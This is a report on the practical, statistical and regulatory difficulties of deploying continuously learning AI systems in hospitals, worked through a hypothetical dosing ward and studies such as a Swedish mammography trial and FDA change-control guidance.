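Other outcomes need a clinician's judgement. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that searches clinical notes for side effects of immunotherapy, a cancer treatment. The team needed notes with agreed answers to measure the system's accuracy, and producing them took about six months. Two people labelled each note, and an oncologist settled disagreements, such as whether a side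 effect was confirmed or only one possible diagnosis. The developers of a locked model can do most of this work before launch. A learning system whose reward depends on such a judgement needs a judgement for every new patient, and it cannot learn from that patient until the reviewers finish.

A system that works can also prevent a hospital from collecting the data the system needs. Stanford's models were meant to discourage blood tests with predictable results. If doctors stopped ordering those tests, nobody would learn whether the predictions had been right. Corbin and colleagues warn that simply retraining a model on the remaining data can do more harm than good. They recommend choosing at random which predictions to show, so that analysts can correct for the missing results.

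### Staff, money and waiting

Stanford spent less than $300 on cloud computing to run 12 models for five weeks, but the work also required engineers to connect the data, data scientists to build and monitor the models, specialists in the hospital's record software, and network and security staff.

Gallifant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own project and from interviews with 21 of the people involved. They estimate that more than 80% of the effort went into five "heavy lifts": data integration, model validation, ensuring economic value, managing drift, and governance. The rest went into developing the model and its prompts. The estimate is one team's account of one project, which used a ready-made language model from OpenAI. Researchers who designed their own learning algorithm would probably spend a larger share of their effort on development, but they would still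 have to do the other work.

Data integration was the immunotherapy team's biggest engineering problem. Early projects at the hospital group had tried to read notes as doctors wrote them, but the complexity stalled the work before anyone had shown that it was worthwhile. The immunotherapy team also planned a real-time system, then realized that staff had 96 hours to register each affected patient for research, so it switched to a database that the hospital refreshed every 24 to 36 hours. The dosing ward could also use delayed data for its updates, since it sees a new patient only every 44 hours on average, but it would need more current data to choose a dose for someone who had just arrived.

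The field guide also estimates what a hospital needs in order to run clinical systems built on language models, at three levels of investment:

| Level | Time to set up | Full-time staff | Yearly cost | Real-time decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Up to 6 weeks | 3–5 | $0.6–1 million | Not advised |
| Sustainable | About 3 months | 6–10 | $1.2–2.4 million | Possible with trade-offs |
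| Scale | 6 months or more | Over 10 | $2.6 million or more | Fully feasible |

If the dosing ward alone paid for the middle level, the cost would be $6,000 to $12,000 per patient. Giving every patient dose B instead of splitting patients evenly between the two doses gains ten successes a year, so each extra success would cost at least $120,000. A system that chooses between two doses needs far less computing than one that reads millions of notes, but that would save only a little because salaries make up about three quarters of these budgets. The investment makes sense only if many projects share the staff and the data connections, as Gallifant and colleagues recommend.

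Some of the delay is waiting time. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford took eight to ten months to audit two models for fairness and reliability, although the work took only 115 hours, or about three weeks for one person. The field guide warns that security requests can take several months and advises teams to submit them on the first day.

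Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said at a meeting that he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. There is little published research to test that opinion against. In *Bridging the Gap*, Peek, Capurro and colleagues (2024) found 31 recent papers on putting AI decision support into practice. Twenty-two reported what doctors and others thought about such systems, three tested whether using one was feasible, and two described the technical infrastructure.

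### When clinicians change the treatment

The 30% override rate on the dosing ward is an assumption, but real clinicians depart from AI advice often and in complicated ways. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four patients from past records who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of them, the clinicians saw advice from a reinforcement learning model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

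Seven clinicians ignored the advice every time. Two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the amount, or delaying part of the treatment. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours to see if they worked. Overall, the clinicians made the same choice as the model about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen its advice.

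Negotiated treatments are hard to learn from because the model's 25 possible actions describe only how much fluid and vasopressor a patient receives in a four-hour block. If fluids at noon and a vasopressor at two o'clock save a patient, the data show that the patient got both but not that the order mattered.

A more serious problem is that clinicians often act on information that the system lacks. Eleven of the 24 said that a check at the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan, would help. Suppose that a quarter of patients on the dosing ward look very ill in a way that the record does not capture. Treatment succeeds for 30% of these patients on A and 40% on B, and for 70% of the others on A and 80% on B, so the overall rates are still 60% and 70%. The system suggests each dose to half the patients at random, and doctors follow it except that they give B to everyone who looks very ill. Treatment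 then succeeds for 64% of the patients who received B and 70% of those who received A. B appears six points worse because all the very ill patients received it, even though it is ten points better for both groups.

The ward can avoid this mistake by comparing patients according to the dose the system suggested, because the system made its suggestions at random. Treatment succeeds in 70% of patients for whom it suggested B and 62.5% of those for whom it suggested A, so B is correctly ahead. But the difference is 7.5 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 1,240 patients, or six years.

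The sepsis study probably exaggerates how often clinicians would reject advice, because Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the model's advice differed from usual practice, and no real patient depended on the decisions. Doctors who already use both doses would probably follow a dosing system more readily. Still, the comparison of 42% with 33% shows that agreement with a system can greatly overstate its influence. If a dosing system raised the share of patients on B only from 33% to 42%, the success rate would rise by less than one percentage point, and a trial would need about 90,000 patients to detect the change.

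### How a Swedish trial enrolled 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a medical AI trial of that size, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, the software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the scans with the highest scores, about 7%, went to a second radiologist.

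The main outcome was the rate of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. This was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.18, just below the researchers' limit of 1.2, so AI screening met their standard for being no worse. It also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and didn't raise more false alarms.

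The trial enrolled about 175 women a day, nearly as many as the dosing ward treats in a year. Sweden's national screening programme was already inviting all women aged 40 to 74, and the researchers added information about the trial to the invitations. The ethics authority waived written consent, so women took part unless they opted out at their visit. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 172 of 106,106 women opted out.

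Screening also avoids many of the data problems on the dosing ward. Each woman had a standard examination on one manufacturer's machines, and the image archive automatically assigned her scan to a group. When the software failed to analyse 342 scans, radiologists read them in the usual way. Extra work is one of the most common barriers that Peek and colleagues found in reviews of decision support, but here the AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

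Radiologists made the final decision about whom to call back. They were told to call back the women with the riskiest 1% or so of scans, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39% of these women. The trial could tolerate such departures from the instructions because it was so large and because it compared the two ways of screening as a whole.

Even with a regional cancer registry, outcomes came slowly in the screening trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The registry recorded diagnoses with a delay, so for a safety check on the first 80,000 women they also had to go through the records of every woman called back, nearly 1,700. The main outcome needed two years of follow-up, and the first woman's two years ended in April 2023, four months after the last woman had enrolled.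 An online-learning system rewarded on this outcome would have handled every scan in the trial before it could count any woman as free of cancer for the full two years.

The software was almost certainly a locked model throughout. Both earlier reports give its version as Transpara 1.7.0. So does *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026), which covers the final results. Lång and colleagues planned to store the scans to test later versions on them. A hospital could not test a new dosing policy on past patients this way, because it knows only how each patient did on the dose they received.

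Other large trials of medical AI share several of these features. One British trial tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the trial ran at five NHS trusts for about a year and a half, using one named version of the software. Among 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Hospitals can therefore run large trials of medical AI, including ones that find no benefit, when the software reads a routine image and doesn't change.

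The software in the Swedish trial was fixed, but the way radiologists used it may have changed. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it in the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end of enrolment. Chance could explain the increase, but Hernström and colleagues suggest radiologists may have become better at working with the AI and more willing to trust it.

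## Why is a system that keeps changing hard to measure?

A trial result normally describes the treatment that hospitals will go on to use. An online-learning system changes its policy during the trial, so the overall success rate is an average over many policies. Suppose the dosing ward's system starts by giving each dose to half the patients and shifts steadily over a year until 90% get dose B. The first policy has a success rate of 65% and the last one 69%. The overall rate for the year is about 67%, which doesn't match the success rate of the policy the ward started with or the one it will use next.

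### The final policy and the learning procedure

If the hospital plans to lock the policy at the end of the year, it needs to know the value of that final policy. The cleanest test is to stop the learning and compare the locked policy with the starting one on new patients. But 69% and 65% are close, so an ordinary two-group trial would need about 4,300 patients, which would take 22 years on the ward.

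A hospital that plans to install the same software and let it learn from its own patients needs to know the value of the learning procedure instead. Gazi and colleagues define a policy as a sequence of rules, each of which may depend on everything that has happened so far, so their definition covers learning procedures too. Under this definition, an online-learning system is a single fixed policy, because the same history always leads to the same odds of choosing each action. Its value is its average result over all the histories it could encounter.

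Suppose the procedure settles on dose B in nine hospitals out of ten and gets stuck on dose A in the tenth. Its long-run average rate is 69%, but no hospital has that rate, since nine have 70% and one has 60%. A trial in five hospitals has a 59% chance of including none where the procedure gets stuck. Researchers would need 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of seeing it get stuck at least once.

Either estimate depends on good records. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers log decisions, system states and software versions, so that anyone can replay a logged state and check that it produces the same decision. Without this log, an analyst can't tell whether two similar patients had different odds because the system had learned or because somebody had changed its code.

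### Why simple averages run low

The obvious estimate of a dose's success rate, its successes divided by its patients, is too low on average when the system chooses doses based on earlier results. This happens even with three patients, if one of the first two gets dose A, the other gets dose B, and the third gets whichever dose did better, or B if they tied.

In 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6), B's first patient fails and A's succeeds. The third patient then gets A, and B's record ends at zero out of one. A second patient on B would have succeeded 70% of the time and counted for half of B's record, raising its success rate to 35% on average. Missing that patient lowers B's expected average by 0.18 × 35 = 6.3 points, from 70% to 63.7%.

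The same 18% of cases lower dose A's average recorded success rate by 3.6 points. In these cases, A's first patient succeeded, so its record is a lucky 100%, and the third patient lowers it to 80% on average. When A's first patient fails, the third patient always gets B, so A's record has no chance to rise.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens generally. With two treatments, if better results for a treatment never make the system less likely to choose it, that treatment's average is biased downward whenever the number of patients who receive it depends on its results. They extend the proof to Thompson sampling, the dosing ward's method. In their simulations of a more sophisticated learner, the bias soon faded for the best treatment but could persist for the inferior ones. A ward that learned well could therefore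 end up with a fair estimate for B and a low one for A, which would exaggerate B's advantage.

The usual correction relies on the action probabilities that the system stored. For dose B and *T* patients, it is

estimate = (1/*T*) × Σ (outcome of patient *t* / probability that patient *t* would get B),

where the sum covers only the patients who got B. A patient who had a 10% chance of B counts ten times, standing in for nine others who got A. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show that this estimate is unbiased when patients are alike over time, even though earlier outcomes set the later odds.

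Weighting makes the estimate noisier, especially when the dose is rarely given. The table shows the standard error (a typical size for the chance error) of B's estimated success rate after 100 patients at constant odds.

| Chance of getting B | Each patient on B counts as | Standard error with weighting alone | Standard error with a good starting guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 patients | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |
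| 50% | 2 patients | 9.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 10% | 10 patients | 25.5 points | 14.5 points |

At a 10% chance, each success adds ten percentage points to the estimate, so eleven successes would put B's success rate at 110%. The last column uses a refined method that starts with a guess based on earlier patients and corrects it using the weighted outcomes. A poor guess makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

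Even an unbiased estimate can have a misleading margin of error. Hadad and colleagues simulated a trial of two equally good treatments that split patients evenly in the first half and then gave 90% of them the treatment that was ahead. The weighted estimates for a treatment clustered tightly when it had early luck and spread widely when it did not, so together they did not follow the bell curve that ordinary 95% intervals assume. To correct this, the researchers give less weight to periods when a treatment was rarely assigned. In large samples this restores the bell curve, but it introduces a small bias that disappears as data accumulate.

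None of this helps once the system has stopped giving dose A. To prevent that, the ward could require the system to choose each dose with a probability of at least 10%, which would cause about one extra failure in every 100 patients while the limit was in force. If doctors override the system, weighting by its stored probabilities measures the effect of its suggestions, not of the doses given.

### How ten acceptable updates can lose ten points

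A hospital could make the system easier to measure by updating in batches and testing each version before it goes live. But performance can decline steadily even if every version passes its test. Suppose the ward accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the version in use. If the first version succeeds in 70% of patients and each update lowers that by one point, the success rate after ten updates is 60%, no better than giving everyone dose A.

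A one-point limit is also far stricter than the ward could enforce. Showing that a new version is no more than one point worse would take about 33,000 patients on each version, even if the two were equally good. With 100 patients on each, the ward could expect to rule out only losses of about 18 points or more.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. An update passed if tests showed that it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lost no more than five points on the other. The researchers tried several ways of choosing what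 to compare it with:

| Rule for approving updates | Final sensitivity when proposed updates slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when they rise, then alternately fall and rise | Average sensitivity while a model learns from growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow none | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
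| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Allow all | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version produced bio-creep in the first simulation, and specificity fell by almost as much as sensitivity. Comparing only with the first version worked there but did badly in the second simulation, because the first version was poor and later ones could lose most of their gains and still pass. The safest rule compared each update with every approved version and capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any 15 rounds. But in the case most like online learning (the last column), this rule delayed good updates, and average sensitivity was almost ten points lower than with no checks.

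These rules were meant for stable conditions. When the better of two models kept changing, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model left unchanged. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling updates in between.

Any of these rules would be harder to apply on the dosing ward. Two dosing policies can't be tested on the same patient the way two versions of diagnostic software can be tested on the same scans, and a system that updates after every patient produces 200 versions a year. There is also little evidence from real use. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) found that only six of 416 AI medical devices were reported to have been retrained, and regulators' requirements for planned updates don't produce that evidence by themselves.

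### When successful treatment hides the danger

When a system helps doctors prevent harm, the resulting data understate the risk patients would face without extra treatment. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors act on the flags and prevent 30 of those deteriorations. The record now shows 20 events among 100 patients, so a model retrained on it estimates the risk for such patients at 20% instead of 50%. If the hospital gives extra treatment only to patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the new model stops flagging such patients, they no longer get the treatment, and 50 in every 100 deteriorate.

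Anyone monitoring the original model would also be misled, because its flags now seem right 20% of the time instead of 50%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, keeping the model's predictions the same throughout. When the flags raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of flags that were correct was about 65% too low. A hospital that took those figures at face value might scrap a model because its flags had led to treatment that worked.

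*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) looked at what retraining then does, in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured the effect on specificity:

- After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
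- A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if its developers built it after the hospital had begun using another model, for kidney injury.
- When both models came into use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

A hospital can spoil one model's data by introducing another. No updating method worked in every setting. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site and to track when predictions change clinicians' decisions.

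*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one remedy, which is to choose a random group of patients for whom the software calculates no score. Doctors treat this holdout set as they would without the software, and developers retrain the model only on its outcomes. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Without a holdout set, the next version of the model would underestimate the risk, because some women with high scores would have avoided pre-eclampsia by taking aspirin.

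Holding patients out can harm them. If the hospital in the example held out 10 of every 100 patients it would otherwise flag, about three more would deteriorate, assuming their doctors did not spot the danger unaided. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout is still often the ethical choice, because an inaccurate score puts everyone at risk, while a holdout set limits the harm to the people in it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm need only grow with the two-thirds power of the population, so with eight times as many patients the harm per patient halves. The case is therefore stronger for a national screening programme than for one ward, where a 10% holdout supplies 20 patients a year.

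Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a tool's output becomes hard to defend once the tool is part of standard care. They would instead estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back, so the example's total would be 20 + 30 = 50. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations, but real hospitals don't know how many events were prevented. Estimating that number requires the untestable assumption that the record includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

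Developers can also keep the old score in use and train a second one to predict the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the first. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) discusses this option and notes that ordinary retraining is fine if nobody acts on the score. If doctors do act on it, repeated retraining may settle on a score that correctly predicts the risk after doctors respond to it, which isn't necessarily desirable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable score might put this patient's risk at 30%, leading doctors to give milder treatment than the patient needs.

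The dosing ward's system is less exposed to this problem than a risk score. It records which dose each patient received and learns a success rate for each dose, so a good result on B counts as evidence for B. The problem returns if staff respond to the system in ways it doesn't record. For example, if nurses watch patients on one dose more closely and step in early, the system attributes the benefit of their care to that dose.

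### Telling drift from learning

Patients, practice and data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. ACP Internist reports that such changes altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at several hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, and that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off.

Drift is especially confusing if it happens while the system is shifting its odds. Suppose the ward treats 100 patients with even odds of dose A or B, then 100 sicker patients with a 90% chance of B. Between the two groups, B's success rate falls from 70% to 50% and A's from 60% to 40%, so B stays ten points better. But most of B's patients come from the sicker group and most of A's from the healthier one, so the simple averages are 57.1% for B and 56.7% for A. Weighting each result by the inverse of its stored action probability gives 60% and 50%, which restores the ten-point difference. *Design-based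 theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) analyses weighted estimates of this kind. Its target is the average over the patients who actually took part, which is sensible when no stable wider population exists.

A system that counts all past results equally will be slow to detect drift. If B has succeeded in 210 of 300 patients and its true success rate then falls to 50%, another 300 patients have to receive B before its average drops to 60%, the level of dose A. That would take 18 months on the ward and cause about 30 extra failures. Discarding old results sooner would shorten the delay, but each estimate would then be based on fewer patients, and the system would more often mistake random variation for a real change.

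For diagnostic software, the FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two kinds of change by testing the old version on the new data:

learning = new version on new data − old version on new data

potential = old version on old data − old version on new data

The change in performance that a hospital observes equals learning (the gain from updating the system) minus potential (the drop caused by a change in the test cases). In one toy example, performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 although learning is zero, because the new test cases are easier. A third measure, retention, averages the new version's performance on earlier datasets, giving less weight to older ones.

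The reverse could happen on the dosing ward. In January the system gives each dose to half the patients, and 65% of treatments succeed. By June it gives B to 90% of patients, but sicker patients have lowered both doses' success rates by eight points, so only 61% of treatments succeed. Under the January policy, 57% would have succeeded with the June patients. The change due to learning is therefore +4 points and the change in potential is -8, which add up to the observed fall of 4 points. A manager who saw only the fall might switch off a system that was helping.

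Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on an X-ray classifier that they updated four times as the mix of patients and images changed. When the change was gradual, learning kept pace with potential. When they allowed only the model's last layer to change, learning never caught up and performance declined. In an experiment with faster change, performance was best at the step where potential was lowest, which suggests that easier cases helped more than the update did. The calculation is simple for X-rays because the old version can read the new images. The ward cannot measure the 57% directly, because nobody saw how the June patients would have done on the January policy. It has to estimate the figure from the randomised choices.

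Studies of past records suggest that drift is often slow enough for batch updates. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 over the next six years. Without retraining, it ranked a random admitted patient above a random patient sent home 87.5% of the time. Retraining every six months raised this to 89.3%, and every three months to 89.2%. In a children's emergency department, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that weekly retraining reduced calibration error, a measure of the gap between predicted and actual admission rates, from 0.052 to 0.031. Nobody acted on the predictions in either simulation, so they couldn't distort the labels used for retraining, as they might in live use.

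Sometimes only the record-keeping changes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks for delirium and sepsis had stopped matching recorded rates. The researchers suspect that hospitals had changed how they assigned diagnosis codes at discharge, but they did not confirm this. If an online-learning system were rewarded based on those codes, a change in coding alone would alter how it treated patients.

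### Would "dynamic deployments" solve the problem?

Rosenthal and colleagues propose dynamic deployment, in which training, use and monitoring happen at the same time and the system changes in response to feedback. They would judge the whole system by patient outcomes. The feedback could be readmissions within 30 days or the time doctors spend on each note, and the response could be to retrain the model, redesign the screen or train the staff. A locked model is the special case in which nobody uses the feedback. They mainly had large language models in mind, and expect more benefit in writing notes than in reading images.

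A control group solves much of the first problem if patients are assigned to it at random. If a coin toss at admission decides whether a patient's dose comes from the learning system or from doctors alone, earlier results never affect the toss, so the simple success rates of the two groups are unbiased. This holds however much the system shifts its odds within its own group. The result covers the system's whole run, including its early mistakes, but it is still only one run. Doctors who noticed the system moving towards B might also start prescribing B to the control group, which would shrink the difference.

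A control group only partly protects against bio-creep. With enough patients, it could reveal that a system had become worse than usual care. But if usual care succeeds in 65% of patients, a system that improves to 70% and then falls to 66% still looks better than usual care. Similarly, poor updates passed in Feng's simulations when they were compared with a weak first version.

Judging the system by patient outcomes also avoids one of the mistakes caused by altered labels, because 20 deteriorations instead of 50 counts as an improvement. But the system can still retrain on the misleading count of 20. The control group could supply the missing information by also serving as a holdout set, if the hospital is willing to keep it for as long as the system keeps learning.

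A decline in measured performance doesn't always mean that a system is getting worse. On the dosing ward in June, success fell while the system was improving, and in Ansari's simulation a model seemed less accurate because treatment was working. Rosenthal and colleagues are least convincing when they treat gradually worsening performance as a clear sign that the system as a whole isn't functioning well, and call for feedback loops to respond whatever the cause. A feedback loop that retrained the model after a decline like the one in Ansari's simulation would automatically make the mistake with the 100 flagged patients.

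They also allow dynamic deployments without a control group. A hospital would then depend on monitoring alone, for which there is little evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after development, some of which did not involve live use. Their earlier survey of 25 reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), found wide agreement that hospitals should monitor these systems but no standard for how bad results must get before someone intervenes, or what that person should do.

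## What permissions does a live test need?

An ethics committee will almost certainly have to approve the dosing ward's 40-patient proof of concept before it starts, and a device regulator may have to as well. Both usually approve interventions that stay the same, but the ward's dosing policy changes after every patient. The hospital can address this by describing the learning procedure and its limits in advance, though regulators have published little about how detailed that description has to be.

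### Research or quality improvement?

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that changes its dosing only to help its own patients is doing quality improvement, which usually needs no ethics review. An online-learning system can look like quality improvement, since it uses the ward's outcomes to treat the ward's patients. Random assignment alone doesn't make a project research. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, has run randomised tests of reminder letters and follow-up phone calls as quality improvement.

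The proof of concept is harder to classify that way. It tests whether the system justifies a larger trial, probably in other hospitals, and it chooses a drug dose by random draw, which matters more to a patient than a letter does. The UK's Health Research Authority offers a short decision tool with questions on whether the study randomises patients, whether it changes their care from accepted standards, and whether its findings will be generalisable. The ward would answer yes to the first and third questions, so it should expect research review.

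A hospital could instead switch the system on permanently and call it quality improvement. Its patients would then face the same random draws with less protection, so the label seems a poor basis for deciding how much scrutiny a learning system needs.

### Ethics review and consent

A US ethics committee, called an institutional review board, checks that a study keeps risks as low as a sound design allows and that the likely benefits and knowledge justify them. It also reviews how the researchers select patients, obtain consent, protect privacy and monitor safety. For the dosing ward, the committee would need to see the reward, the list of permitted doses, any limits on the odds of choosing each dose, the fallback and the stopping rule. It should examine the reward closely, because a system that scores a death the same as any other failure could pass every other check. The committee also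 has to decide how uneven the odds can become before equipoise no longer justifies choosing a dose at random.

Patients normally consent themselves, or a parent or legal representative consents for them. Doctors and nurses may be research participants too, because a first test records how often they follow the system's advice.

A US ethics committee can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm patients' rights or welfare. In December 2023, the FDA adopted a similar waiver for the trials it oversees. The Swedish screening trial included patients unless they opted out, and the ward's staff might argue for the same arrangement because doctors already use both doses.

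That argument has failed before. A US trial called SUPPORT randomly assigned about 1,300 premature babies to the lower or upper part of the usual range of blood oxygen levels. In the lower group, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the upper group. Among survivors, 8.6% of the lower group and 17.9% of the upper group had severe eye disease. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections criticised the consent forms for not properly warning parents about these risks, though many doctors and ethicists objected that both levels were standard care. With only 40 patients, the ward can easily ask each one, so it would be hard to show that consent was impracticable.

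Writing the consent form is harder. The first patient has an even chance of each dose, but by the twentieth the odds may be three to one in favour of B. US rules provide for telling participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, and a shift in the odds could count as one. But a patient who knows that the system favours B and then receives A has a good reason to withdraw, and if several do, the ward loses outcomes mainly from dose A. One reasonable compromise is to tell every patient how the system learns and how far the odds can move, and to let an independent safety committee decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop.

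### When the software is an investigational device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exclusion applies. One exclusion covers some decision-support software for health professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this exclusion depends partly on whether the software supports or replaces their judgement, and on whether they can independently review the basis for its advice.

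The ward's software could show doctors that dose B has succeeded 7 times in 10 and dose A 6 times in 10. But when the random draw selects A, the software recommends the dose with the worse record, and the doctor has no medical reasoning to review. A hospital would be unwise to assume that exploration qualifies for the exclusion.

If the software is a device and FDA has not authorised it for this use, the test falls under the rules for investigational devices. If the device could pose a serious risk to patients, both FDA and the ethics committee must approve the study. For other devices, only the committee must approve it, and the record-keeping and monitoring requirements are lighter. The study's sponsor first judges the risk, but the committee or FDA can overrule that judgement. Software that chooses between two common doses of a mild drug might qualify for the lighter requirements, but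 software that chooses doses of a blood thinner probably would not.

The hospital also has to check the rules on drug trials, because the software assigns a drug. US rules exempt many studies of drugs already on the market if the study is not meant to support a new use and does not significantly increase the risk.

### Writing a protocol for a policy that will change

A trial protocol is written before the first patient enrols and describes what patients will receive. SPIRIT-AI, a 2020 guideline on protocols for AI trials, calls for researchers to state which version of the algorithm they will use. The ward could name the first version, but the algorithm would go through 39 more versions by the last patient.

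US researchers generally cannot change an approved study without their ethics committee's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard. If each update counted as a change, the ward would need a new approval about every two days. FDA's rules for investigational devices are more flexible and let a sponsor make some changes in response to what it learns during the study, then notify the agency within five working days, as long as the changes do not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. Even so, the ward would have to send a notice for almost every patient.

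A sensible protocol would define the intervention as the learning procedure and specify the starting policy, the update formula, the reward, the limits on the odds and the conditions for stopping. A shift from even odds to three to one would then be part of the approved study. The FDA already accepts adaptive trials whose investigators plan the changes in advance, as the Michigan ECMO team did with its urn.

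But a reviewer could work out on paper everything that urn might do. If the ward used a neural network with thousands of parameters, the protocol could state the exact update formula and still nobody could list the policies it might produce. The committee would in effect be approving the limits on the system's behaviour, so those limits would need more testing than the formula. Repairs to faulty code would still need approval as ordinary changes, unless they removed an immediate hazard.

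### What a change control plan can cover

A company that wanted to sell the dosing software would need FDA to authorise it. Any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would normally require another submission, but a predetermined change control plan lets FDA review specified changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and agency staff stressed in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that they are optional. A plan covers changes to an authorised product, so it would not permit the ward's first test. However, a company could use that test to start collecting the evidence for a plan.

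FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each intended change. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change, and what results the change must achieve before release. The impact assessment covers the benefits, the risks and how the company will reduce those risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

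Once FDA has authorised a plan, the company can make the listed changes without another submission, provided that it follows the protocol. For the dosing software, the boundary might look like this:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Odds of B move from 50% to 75%, within limits of 10% and 90% | Yes, if the plan describes the automatic update and its tests |
| The software starts reading kidney results from a second brand of analyser | Yes, if the plan lists the new input |
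| Patients with weak kidneys get their own odds | Possibly, if the plan names the group and a way to test the change |
| The software adds a third, higher dose | Probably not, because the risks differ |
| The software orders the dose without a doctor | Probably not, because its intended use would change |

Under FDA's guidance, a plan can in principle cover updates that software makes by itself, at any frequency from once a year to continuously. A company can also propose different changes at different hospitals if it explains what local conditions would justify them. But FDA promises only to consider plans for automatic updates. It warns that they add complexity, suggests guardrails that limit how far the updates can go, and advises companies to discuss them with the agency before applying.

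A plan to let the software learn whatever works best would not meet FDA's standard, because FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each of which the company can verify and validate. FDA also expects test data that was not used in training and that generally comes from different hospitals. A company with scan-reading software can keep a set of scans for checking every update. The dosing company would need records of patients elsewhere who had received A or B at random, and it would have to check the software against those records automatically before each new patient.

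Some guardrails would also work badly on a single ward. Suppose the software checks results after every 50 patients and suspends learning if 27 or fewer of those patients had a successful result. If the true success rate is 70%, about 1% of checks would suspend learning by mistake. If the rate has fallen to 60%, only 23% of checks would suspend learning, so it would continue for about a year on average before being suspended. Limits on the odds protect patients from the first day because they don't depend on detecting a problem.

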